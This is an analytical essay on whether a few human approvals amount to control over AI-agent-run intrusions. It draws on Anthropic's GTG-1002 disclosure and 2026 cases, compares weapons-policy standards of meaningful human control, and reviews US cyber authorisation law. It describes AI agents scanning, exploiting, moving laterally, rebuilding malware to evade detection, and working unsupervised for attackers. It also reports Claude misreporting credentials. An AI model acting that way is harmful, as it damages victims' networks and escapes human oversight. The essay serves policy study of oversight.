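# Whether a Few Human Approvals Amount to Control over AI-Run Cyber Operations

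## How people and AI share an intrusion

A cyber operation uses computers to spy on, disrupt or damage somebody else's computers. For most of the field's history people did this work themselves, with software for the repetitive parts. Since 2025 some groups have handed most of it to AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take many steps towards a goal someone has given it, without a new instruction for each step. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from the US Army Cyber Institute, uses the term similarly, for systems "capable of action without direct human oversight". People still choose the targets, and at a few points the agents stop until someone approves. It is not obvious how much control those few approvals give people.

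The best-documented case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, detected in mid-September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic labelled the group behind it GTG-1002 and assessed with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group used Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs code. According to Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

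### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through the same broad stages. The attackers choose a target and scan it to find out what machines and services it runs and where the weak spots might be. Then they break in (exploitation). Once inside, they collect usernames and passwords (credentials) and use them to move through the network to more valuable machines. Finally, they take the data out.

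Some steps in an intrusion raise the stakes more than others. Scanning happens constantly across the internet and leaves the target mostly unchanged, while breaking in is a crime in most countries. A step that raises the stakes in this way is an escalation point. An approval checkpoint is a point where an operation should not continue until a person says yes. Anyone who wants only a few checkpoints has an obvious reason to put them at escalation points, as GTG-1002 did.

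What the attackers do with their access also matters. An espionage operation copies information, while an effects operation disrupts, alters or destroys systems or data. Both kinds can go through the same early stages, so the same human approval to break in may lead to stolen documents or to a disabled control room at a power company. The distinction isn't exact. GTG-1002 ran an espionage operation, but in one intrusion Claude also altered the victim's system by creating an extra account to keep a way back in.

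Three standard terms describe a person's role in an automated operation. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop its actions. A single operation can fit all three at different moments. GTG-1002's operators were in the loop at the escalation points and, at best, on the loop during the hours in between.

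### What the operators did

Before any intrusion began, the operators built a software framework that split each attack into small tasks, passed them to many separate instances of Claude, tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and said it took a lot of human labour. Once it was built, an operator would enter a target and click a button.

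Scanning then ran without human guidance, against several targets in parallel. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, wrote up its findings and then stopped. Anthropic lists three decisions that people made: whether to go from scanning to active exploitation, whether to use stolen credentials to move through the network, and how much data to take out and keep. For the second decision, people reviewed the stolen credentials and authorised access to "particularly sensitive systems", which suggests that ordinary machines on the victim's network did not need separate approval.

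Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, named the same three approval points under oath in December 2025. In his statement, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said the models "still requested approval" at each and listed this among the campaign's limitations. Human approval makes sense as a limitation here because the operators giving it were running the attack and had no wish to restrain it. They had to check because Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work, and the checking slowed them down. They would probably drop an approval once the model became reliable enough to do without it.

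Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work and that people supplied 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. It based the estimate on the operation's tempo, request volume and activity patterns, but gave no formula. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude did the work of a ten-person team under one human operator.

The report includes two more concrete examples. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the human operator spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude had already downloaded the data by then. The ratios of machine time to human time are as follows.

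| Example | AI's work | Operator's work | Ratio, short ends of both ranges | Ratio, long ends of both ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 30 to 1 | 24 to 1 |
| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 24 to 1 | 18 to 1 |

These ratios assume that short reviews went with short jobs. If they did not, the ratio could have been as low as 6 to 1 in either example, or as high as 120 to 1 for the break-in and 72 to 1 for the database. On the matched figures, the operator accounts for about 3 to 5 percent of the combined working time, well under the 10 to 20 percent of effort that Anthropic attributes to people overall. People presumably spent the rest of their effort choosing targets and directing the campaign between reviews. None of these percentages measures control. A judge may spend ten minutes on a search warrant after the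 police have spent a month on the case, and still decide whether they can enter the house.

The widely quoted figure of four to six human decisions comes from a shorter post that Anthropic published alongside the full report on 13 November 2025, under the same title. The post gives "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign"; the full report does not include the figure. The three listed approvals, plus the choice of target, make four. Klein described another to CyberScoop, in which Claude listed what it had found on a target's network and a person reviewed the list before Claude started testing for weaknesses.

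The meaning of "campaign" in that phrase also matters. The full report mostly treats each target as a separate campaign. On that reading, 30 targets would have required at most 120 to 180 decisions, and in practice far fewer, since most of the attempts failed. If the phrase covers the whole operation instead, a single approval must have allowed the agents to attack several victims at once. The per-target reading fits the report's usage better, but the post does not rule out the other.

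### Doubts about the evidence

Nearly everything outsiders know about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and could see only what the group did with it. Criticism began within a day. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the digital traces defenders use to recognise an intruder, and that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and already detectable. Klein responded in CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. This was useful to those partners but left everyone else unable to check the report's claims.

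Others questioned Anthropic's motives. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Daniel Card, another security researcher, calling the affair "a marketing stunt". The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator who had reacted with alarm that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". Anthropic may well have had commercial reasons to publish, but those reasons are not evidence of how many approvals people gave or how much those approvals mattered.

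Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for the disclosure but pointed out that outsiders still did not know "how often humans had to intervene", or where the model had gone wrong. Anthropic has not published the detail that would answer these questions. Its records of Claude would include what the operators typed to Claude, but not an argument between two operators in person or a result that somebody checked with another tool. The minutes in the two examples may therefore understate the human work. They may also overstate the attention behind it, since an operator who took ten minutes to answer a question may not have spent all that time reading.

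MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, also records in its entry for the campaign that a person reviewed and approved a summary before the data left. But the entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it is not independent confirmation.

Anthropic has since largely agreed with Beaumont about the techniques. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. GTG-1002 received the maximum score on their risk scale, yet it used about 30 techniques, as did dozens of actors they rated as medium risk. They thought it stood out because it chained ordinary techniques together through an agent. The scale is Anthropic's own, so the score proves little by itself. The explanation is still plausible, and it identifies the part of the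 operation that matters most for control, which is the software that decides when the AI continues and when it waits.

### Operations reported in 2026

Disclosures in 2026 have answered some of the sceptics who doubted in 2025 that attackers could get this much out of an AI model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that the GTG-1002 way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, helped by attack frameworks that anyone can download. Still, a minority of attackers worked this way. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 used AI to move through a victim's network. Most wanted help with preparation, such as writing malicious code.

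A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 supervised Claude more closely than GTG-1002 did, so approvals did not fall everywhere. A person made each targeting decision while Claude ran commands inside the victims' networks. But whether the group kept a human in the loop depended on the task. It had agents rebuild its malware, unprompted, whenever a security product recognised it, and it had scheduled jobs collect files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

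For some of the work of GTG-50020, a criminal group, an operator kept a file that set the scope for each target, and agents worked through the targets one after another. The group also ran a pipeline in which agents tested web applications and exploited the weaknesses they found in the same workflow, without human supervision. This removed the most important checkpoint, the human approval that GTG-1002 had required between those two steps. GTG-50020 also attacked about thirty AI companies from the same infrastructure in about four days, roughly as many organisations as GTG-1002 attacked in its whole campaign.

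Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for data theft and extortion, often gave the AI only a general goal and let it write and run scripts until it had finished. In about 34 hours, one of them collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate customers of a breached software provider, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic noticed that such operators often did not understand the network they were in and left the specifics to the AI. More checkpoints would do little to make up for that lack of understanding, because an operator who stopped the agents every ten minutes but could not follow what they had found would not be much better able to refuse their next step.

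People kept the decisions they cared about, mainly which targets to attack and what to do with the proceeds. Fewer approvals did not reliably mean more harm. Several of the most serious compromises in Anthropic's 2026 cases came from operations in which a person directed every step. But a Chinese-speaking group, GTG-10007, ran thirteen collection agents on a fixed schedule with no human in the loop, and they gathered public material such as US military web pages.

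Other companies have reported operations with still less human involvement. SecurityBrief Asia reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Google's threat researchers saw attackers take over a cloud resource, then plan, build and run a mass credential theft in under six hours with the help of agents. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, says he expects criminals to favour attacks "faster than we can respond to". The security firm TrendAI analysed a campaign that used 44 agents against targets in Japan, described in The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).

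In November 2026, Google reported an intrusion with no human input. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes exploit_agent, one of a set of tools that trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. The target was France, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*.

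Claims to be "first" need some care. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reported that an Israeli firm had already announced the first end-to-end autonomous attack, against Taiwan's government. Dotterrer and colleagues call GTG-1002 itself "fully automated," though Klein had expressly said it was not fully automatic. People evidently count different approvals when they call an operation "autonomous." Still, the trend toward less human involvement is fairly clear. In the most autonomous case Anthropic had seen in 2025, the AI still stopped several times for human approval. In 2026, some groups kept a person at every step, but at the other extreme no one was involved after launch.

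Someone decided to start even exploit_agent. Few people would say that starting a program is enough to control everything it does, or that control requires approving every command. GTG-1002 is one of the hard cases in between. Its agents made thousands of requests at their peak, while a person answered perhaps four to six times. What must be true of those answers, and of the system that waits for them, for that person to control the rest of the operation?

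## What meaningful human control means in weapons policy

Since 2013, governments, campaigners and lawyers have argued over how much a person must do for an autonomous weapon to count as under human control. Most of them start by defining an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many favour a standard called meaningful human control, which requires people to keep more than nominal control over the use of force. The people who developed this standard did not have GTG-1002 in mind, but they worried from early on about someone approving a machine's action without understanding what it was about to do. The same worry applies to a hacker who approves a break-in after two minutes of reading.

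### Where the phrase came from

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, put the phrase "meaningful human control" at the centre of the debate with a series of policy papers that began in 2013. One of the earliest, from April of that year, dealt with the UK government's policy on "killer robots". Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give several reasons why the phrase caught on. People without technical training can understand it. It leaves the details open, so governments that disagree about them can all endorse it. It also lets negotiators set aside the question of where automation ends and autonomy begins, which they had failed to settle.

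Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", which is a narrower demand than control over a weapon or a war. What it requires depends heavily on what counts as one attack.

Leaving the details open helped the phrase spread, but somebody still had to fill them in. Roff and Moyes (2016) tried to do so in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing for delegates to UN talks. Heather Roff was a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes was the managing partner of Article 36. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. The approval button has therefore been an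 example of insufficient control in this discussion for at least a decade.

### What the main proposals demand

Three other proposals have shaped the debate. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published a primer on the subject in 2015 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, ranked weapons by how much of the targeting a person does. Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of technology, adopted Sharkey's ranking with slight changes and used it to argue that the human control needed depends on the weapon and the setting.

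| Proposal | Operator | Machine | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roff and Moyes | Understands the intended outcome, the technology and the setting; acts in time and can intervene in time | Predictable, reliable and transparent | Builds control into design and training; holds identifiable people accountable |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Makes an informed, conscious decision, knowing enough to ensure that the action is lawful | Has a design that allows effective control | Tests the weapon and trains its operators |
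| Sharkey's levels | Ranges from picking every target to no role after launch | Takes over more of the targeting at each level | No specific demand |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | By default, picks the target personally or from a list of alternatives | Gives people understandable information and its reasons for proposing a target | Trains operators in the weapon's limits; agrees any exceptions with other states |

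Three of these proposals set thresholds that pressing a button alone does not meet, but they differ on what else they require.

Roff and Moyes would ask what the person giving approval knew. In GTG-1002's case, much of what the operator knew about a victim's network presumably came from Claude, whose plan the operator was judging. Claude also reported credentials that did not work, which counts against its reliability. But Roff and Moyes do not specify how much information or reliability is enough, and they admit that doing so would be difficult. An approval could pass their test if the person understood the request well and could still stop the operation afterwards. They also say that a timely intervention might come within picoseconds or within days, and that another system may intervene where people are too slow.

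Roff and Moyes are much stricter about how often a person has to decide. They require someone to exercise control over each attack at the lowest level at which the law calls for a human judgement, so an order from higher up does not count. A weapon may not go on from one attack to the next unless a person orders it to and makes a legal judgement about the new attack. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that the law does not settle in practical terms where one attack stops and another starts. If we borrow the word loosely for an intrusion, and treat the break-in at each company as one attack, then GTG-1002's approvals roughly kept up with its attacks. If each machine the agents entered was a separate attack, then four to six approvals were far too few. Roff and Moyes warn that the more broadly people define an attack, the less a commander can know about the particular things the weapon will hit.

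Horowitz and Scharre would accept an approval more readily. They require an informed, conscious decision by a trained person about a weapon that others have tested, but that person does not need to watch everything that follows. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes their observation that people have fought without perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the invention of the catapult. A rock can't be called back after it is thrown, so the comparison is a fair reply to anyone who demands constant supervision. It works less well for AI agents because an agent, unlike a rock, still has most of its choices to make after it gets permission to enter a network. An approver therefore needs to know how the agent tends to choose as well as where it is going.

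Sharkey's levels, in the version that Amoroso and Tamburrini use, run from most human control to least:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets according to goals people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

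Pressing an approval button is level 3, but a single operation can sit at several levels. GTG-1002's operators chose the victim organisations themselves (level 1) and approved the break-ins that Claude had prepared (level 3). Claude seems to have made its own choices on ordinary machines inside a victim's network. That is level 4 if somebody was watching and able to step in, and level 5 if nobody was.

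Amoroso and Tamburrini turn this ranking into a rule. They think control is meaningful only if a person does three jobs: act as a fail-safe by catching mistakes that the machine's own safeguards miss, ensure that someone can fairly be held to account in a criminal court if the weapon does something that would be a war crime, and ensure that a moral agent, not a machine, takes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property. They conclude that levels 1 and 2 should be the default for every weapon, and that states should have to agree explicitly on any exception.

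By default, then, they do not consider it enough for a person to approve the machine's choice. They would allow it if people have already picked the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed, or if the weapon operates somewhere with no civilians, like the high seas or a desert. They would let a person merely supervise, at level 4, only when the weapon is purely defensive and aimed at objects, like the systems that shoot down incoming rockets. Even where they allow approvals, they want the machine to provide reasons that a person can understand and operators to learn where it is likely to fail.

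Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 almost entirely. Britain's Brimstone missile can search for targets inside a "kill box", an area that an operator marks out. An earlier version that worked only in this way did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and the Royal Air Force had it modified so that a person could pick the target with a laser. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat the kill box as a borderline case, because the operator chooses the box but the missile selects what to hit inside it. They would accept one only if its limits in space and time were so tight that each choice of target still traced back to a person. The file in which GTG-50020's operator set the scope for each target worked much like a kill box.

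They also list features that call for stricter control of a weapon: learned decision-making, the ability to loiter in search of targets, and swarming. AI agents of the kind GTG-1002 used have rough equivalents of all three, since they learned their behaviour in training, worked for hours at a time, and many ran in parallel. By this reasoning, the operator should have chosen from several possible next steps instead of answering yes or no to the one Claude had picked.

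### The US formula: "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States requires something different from meaningful human control, though the wording sounds similar. The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

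The directive's requirement for "appropriate" levels of human judgement over the use of force is about design, so a weapon can satisfy it by allowing people to exercise that judgement. The judgement is over the use of force in general, so it can come well before any particular shot. A commander who switches on a defensive system for one night, in one area, against one type of threat has exercised it even if nobody approves the individual interceptions. The directive does not clearly define "appropriate", so the level can be high for one weapon and low for another.

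The approvals the directive requires are for types of weapon. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before the armed forces field them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or setting requires a new review. A weapon that has passed both reviews may attack many targets without anyone approving each one. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden barrage, and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (force other than physical impact or explosion) against objects.

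One provision that comes closer to a checkpoint requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from the operator before continuing. This requirement applies at any point in the operation where the weapon departs from the plan. GTG-1002's operators gave approvals at fixed stages, and there is no sign that Claude also had to stop when it met something they had not expected.

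Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, explained the policy in a 2019 speech that Jensen quotes, saying that in the US view "there is nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". Human control can help armed forces obey the law, but the US sees no reason to pursue it for its own sake. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticized an earlier version of the directive because it was only a national policy and senior officials could override it. A weapon that fails review one year might pass the next because the policy has changed.

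Congress may write parts of the policy into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", a stronger requirement than designing weapons so that personnel can exercise it. Operators would have to be able to supervise weapons, stop them and take manual control. Weapons would also have to give operators enough data to monitor them and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would track failures and near misses in a central repository, and could not use AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

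Even so, the draft would not require a person to approve each attack. Supervision with the power to intervene is level 4 on Sharkey's scale. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The rules would rely on testing by an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The draft was apparently still undecided in the autumn. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, published around October 2026, the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the same bill. The committee's provisions are binding only if the final act includes them.

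### The UN talks after the 2026 conference

No treaty requires meaningful human control. States have discussed such a treaty for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons and has 128 states parties. They work by consensus, so a few governments can block a decision. In 2019 the parties endorsed a set of guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force. Amoroso and Tamburrini remark that the agreement went no further.

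In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote and revised a "rolling text". In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 had done so, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

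The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), complained that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but thought it was good enough to start negotiations. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the European Journal of International Law's blog, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

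The rolling text seems to have lost its reference to human control, among other things. Earlier versions included wording on human judgement and control appropriate to the context, which gave something both to supporters of meaningful human control and to the United States. In October 2026 the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 reported in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) that language on human control and protection had dropped out of the UN draft. If that is right, the text states will now work from is weaker on human control than the one dozens of them had declared ready for negotiation in 2025.

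At their review conference in November, the parties failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States and Russia, among others, was enough to prevent agreement. On 21 November the parties instead gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

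These talks are about lethal weapons, so even a strong treaty might leave most cyber operations alone.

### When a cyber operation is an "attack"

The Pentagon's directive has explicitly excluded autonomous cyber systems since its 2012 version. The 2023 version, which the Arms Control Association still treated as current policy in mid-2026, does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The directive does not explain the exclusion. The absence of physical force cannot be the reason, since the directive covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force from other weapons. US cyber operations have separate authorisation rules, but the directive's requirement of appropriate human judgement does not apply to them. If Congress wrote the directive's review process into law without widening it, the process would still not cover cyber operations.

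The law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations in war. Its strictest rules on targeting cover "attacks", a term with a much narrower meaning in law than in the news. Under the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, an attack is any violent act against the enemy, including one carried out in self-defence. A software-only operation can still be violent if its effects are. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a non-binding study by an international group of legal experts, treats a cyber operation as an attack if one can reasonably expect it to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Under that definition, causing a power station's generator to tear itself apart would be an attack.

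Lawyers disagree about whether an operation that stops a system from working without physically breaking it counts as an attack. Most of the Tallinn experts would say it does if the victim had to replace physical parts to restore the system, and some would also say so if the victim had to reinstall the operating system. The ICRC goes further and includes operations designed to disable a computer or network, whatever the method. Lawyers also disagree about data. Most of the Tallinn experts did not consider data an "object", so deleting a ministry's records might not be an attack unless it led to further harm.

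Under the law of armed conflict, an espionage operation usually isn't an attack, because copying a file leaves the original in place and injures nobody. Spying can count as an attack if it can be expected to do damage, for example if AI agents scan an old industrial control system that is likely to fail under the traffic. That law also applies only during an armed conflict. GTG-1002 spied on companies and agencies outside any war, so it attacked no one in this legal sense, although its intrusions may well have broken other laws.

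Roff and Moyes's standard is hard to apply directly to cyber espionage because they ask for a human judgement about every attack, and an espionage operation can run from start to finish without an attack.

A broader duty partly fills the gap in wartime. Jensen points out that armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations, including autonomous cyber operations, whether or not they are attacks. The Tallinn experts read the duty as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. An officer who approved a break-in and then went home would struggle to meet it, unless someone else was monitoring the operation or the system itself could take the necessary care.

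### Whether cyber operations need less control or more

The existing rules mostly do not cover cyber operations, so the question is whether the standard should extend to them. One argument is that it can be looser there. An agent that breaks into the wrong server will rarely kill anyone, and the victim can often restore lost files from a backup. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept weaker control for defensive weapons that only hit objects, and the Pentagon exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons from senior review if they are for use against objects. The argument from human dignity is also much weaker here. It is strongest when a machine decides that a person will die, and most people would not feel the same about a machine that decides which folder to copy, though Amoroso and Tamburrini extend the argument to property.

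The opposite argument starts from how hard it is to predict what happens on a network. Roff and Moyes think commanders are less able to foresee outcomes when a weapon is less predictable, the setting is more complex, the area is wider or the operation is longer. All four conditions can apply to cyber operations. NotPetya, destructive software that the United States and its allies attributed to Russia's military, first hit organisations in Ukraine in June 2017 and then spread to companies around the world, at a cost of billions of dollars. Careful design does not remove the problem. Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, was carefully designed to harm only particular equipment, but it still spread to computers in many other countries, although it did little damage there.

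Cyber harm is also harder to reverse than it looks. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but patients will still have missed the surgeries it cancelled in the meantime. Espionage is the least violent kind of cyber operation, but it is one of the hardest to undo. The owner still has the original data, but nobody can make the thief forget what was in it.

Both arguments are sound, but the first is about how bad a mistake would be, and the second is about whether the person approving could have foreseen it. So it makes little sense to set one level of control for all cyber operations. Lighter control than for a missile seems defensible for an agent that can only read files on one network its operators know well. But someone approving software that spreads by itself and can disable whatever it reaches may know less about the consequences than an artillery officer knows about where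 a shell will land, so that approval should be harder to get. An agent with stolen administrator credentials may be able to read files or to spread and disable systems. Whoever approves the use of those credentials is therefore approving the more dangerous possibility too, unless something in the system prevents it.

### The objection that control is the wrong question

Jensen thinks that people who focus too much on how much human control weapons need, including cyber weapons, neglect the most important question, which is whether a weapon can select and attack targets lawfully.

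Jensen's argument is based on Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol, which lists the precautions armed forces must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. They must choose means that keep harm to civilians low, refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive, and cancel the attack if circumstances change. Jensen reads each of these duties as requiring an analysis, and finds nothing in the text that requires a human to do it. If a machine could do it better, insisting on a human would mean accepting more civilian deaths. He writes that the law should demand the "best application possible" rather than the "best application humanly possible". States have never agreed that the law requires more human involvement than Jensen finds in it.

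He also uses an example from Merel Ekelhof, a scholar of military targeting. A fighter pilot sets out to bomb an enemy position in bad weather and never sees it properly. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does no legal analysis. Armed forces routinely attack this way, and nobody considers it unlawful. He uses the example to ask why a hacker's button press should have to be meaningful by itself if the pilot's does not.

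Jensen is right that having a person press a button does not make an operation lawful, and this matters for anyone who merely counts approvals. But Ekelhof's example supports Jensen's argument less than he suggests. The pilot can rely on the system because other people, including a lawyer, reviewed that particular target before take-off. If an AI agent finds a new target during an operation, nobody has reviewed that target. The example shows that control can be spread over many people, as Roff and Moyes also accept, but it gives no reason to think that an operation can do without human control.

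Jensen's own conditions also restore a good deal of control. He accepts that an autonomous cyber system must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the reason comes from outside or from something the system itself has discovered. In an example he cites from the Tallinn Manual, on which he worked, attackers have finished their preparations and are waiting for authorisation. An operator keeps monitoring the target network and must report any material change to the commander as soon as possible. Jensen's reading of the law explains why an approval based on outdated information about the network would be worth little.

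It is also hard to know whether a machine complies. Jensen relies on rigorous weapons reviews, repeated as the system learns. That may work for a missile with a narrow set of targets, but it is harder for an agent that meets a different network every time and writes new code to get into it, because reviewers cannot test it on networks they have never seen. In 2020 Jensen wrote that there was no public record of anyone using fully autonomous cyber tools. Google's November 2026 report of exploit_agent is now such a record, although the intrusion it describes was not part of a war.

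His question also has no answer for most of the operations described so far. The law of armed conflict cannot settle whether GTG-1002's agents distinguished properly between civilian and military targets, since there was no armed conflict and no attack. But a government that runs such agents still has to care which networks they enter, what they take and whether another state might mistake the intrusion for preparation for war. Outside armed conflict, the limits on its agents come largely from its own rules about who may authorise an operation and what the authorisation covers.

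## How states authorise offensive cyber operations

Government hackers usually need permission from someone with the legal power to give it before they break into a foreign network. This permission is authorisation, while control is the power to shape what the hackers then do. An official can authorise an operation without having much control over it, just as an official who signs a building permit has little say in how the builders lay the bricks. Control can also exist without authorisation. GTG-1002's operators had at least some control over their agents, but nobody has shown publicly that a Chinese official authorised the break-ins.

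An authorisation can cover one break-in, a whole operation, or a type of operation that goes on for a year. The wider the authorisation, the more decisions it leaves to whoever carries out the operation. Most of the national rules date from before AI agents could carry out these operations, and they deal mainly with who may give permission.

### Presidential approval and delegation in the United States

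Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 in October 2012, and it became public in June 2013 after Edward Snowden leaked it. It required the president to personally approve any cyber operation, including espionage, that was reasonably likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life, serious damage to property, serious retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its foreign policy or economy. Less consequential operations to alter, disrupt or damage computer systems still went through a review by several agencies, and in some emergencies the defence secretary could act first.

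The practice seems to have been stricter than the text. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the United States used to treat offensive military cyber operations much like nuclear weapons, requiring the president to approve their use. The reviews were also slow. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, Ashley Deeks (2020), a law professor at the University of Virginia, describes the process under Obama as often bogged down in infighting.

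In August 2018 Donald Trump replaced the directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum in 2022 and reportedly kept most of the delegation. The public does not know what limits apply to a delegation, how long it lasts, or how far down the chain of command the secretary may pass it.

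Under a delegation like this, the president approves a type of operation in advance and someone else approves each operation. This does not necessarily weaken control, because a defence secretary or a general may know far more about a given network than a president who sees a two-page summary. But the president's own approval now gives very little information about any single break-in.

Congress passed a similar measure the same month, section 1642 of the annual defence act, which covers Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. If the president and the defence secretary determine that one of these countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the United States in cyberspace, they may authorise US Cyber Command to take proportional action abroad to disrupt the attacks. One determination about a country can therefore support many operations against it. Deeks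 points out that the section also limits automation, because the government has to know who is attacking. The government could not easily use it to justify a system that hit back at every intruder, whoever it was.

### What Congress hears afterwards

Sections 394 to 396 of Title 10 of the US Code set out much of what the US armed forces may do in cyberspace and what they must report.

Section 394 mainly affirms the military's authority to conduct cyber operations, including clandestine ones, when "appropriately authorized". It also classes clandestine military cyber operations as traditional military activity, so they do not need the written presidential finding that US law requires for covert action. Covert action includes much of the CIA's secret work to influence events abroad.

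Section 395 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a "sensitive" military cyber operation. In Deeks's summary, an operation is sensitive if it is meant to cause effects somewhere the United States is not already fighting and has a medium or high probability of political retaliation, detection or collateral effects. An operation that only copies files would often not qualify.

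Section 396 requires the Pentagon to report every quarter on its legal reviews of cyber capabilities meant for use as weapons, and to notify the committees within 48 hours of using an approved one. Sections 395 and 396 both exempt covert action, which the executive reports to the intelligence committees instead. Other provisions require quarterly briefings on the military's offensive cyber operations.

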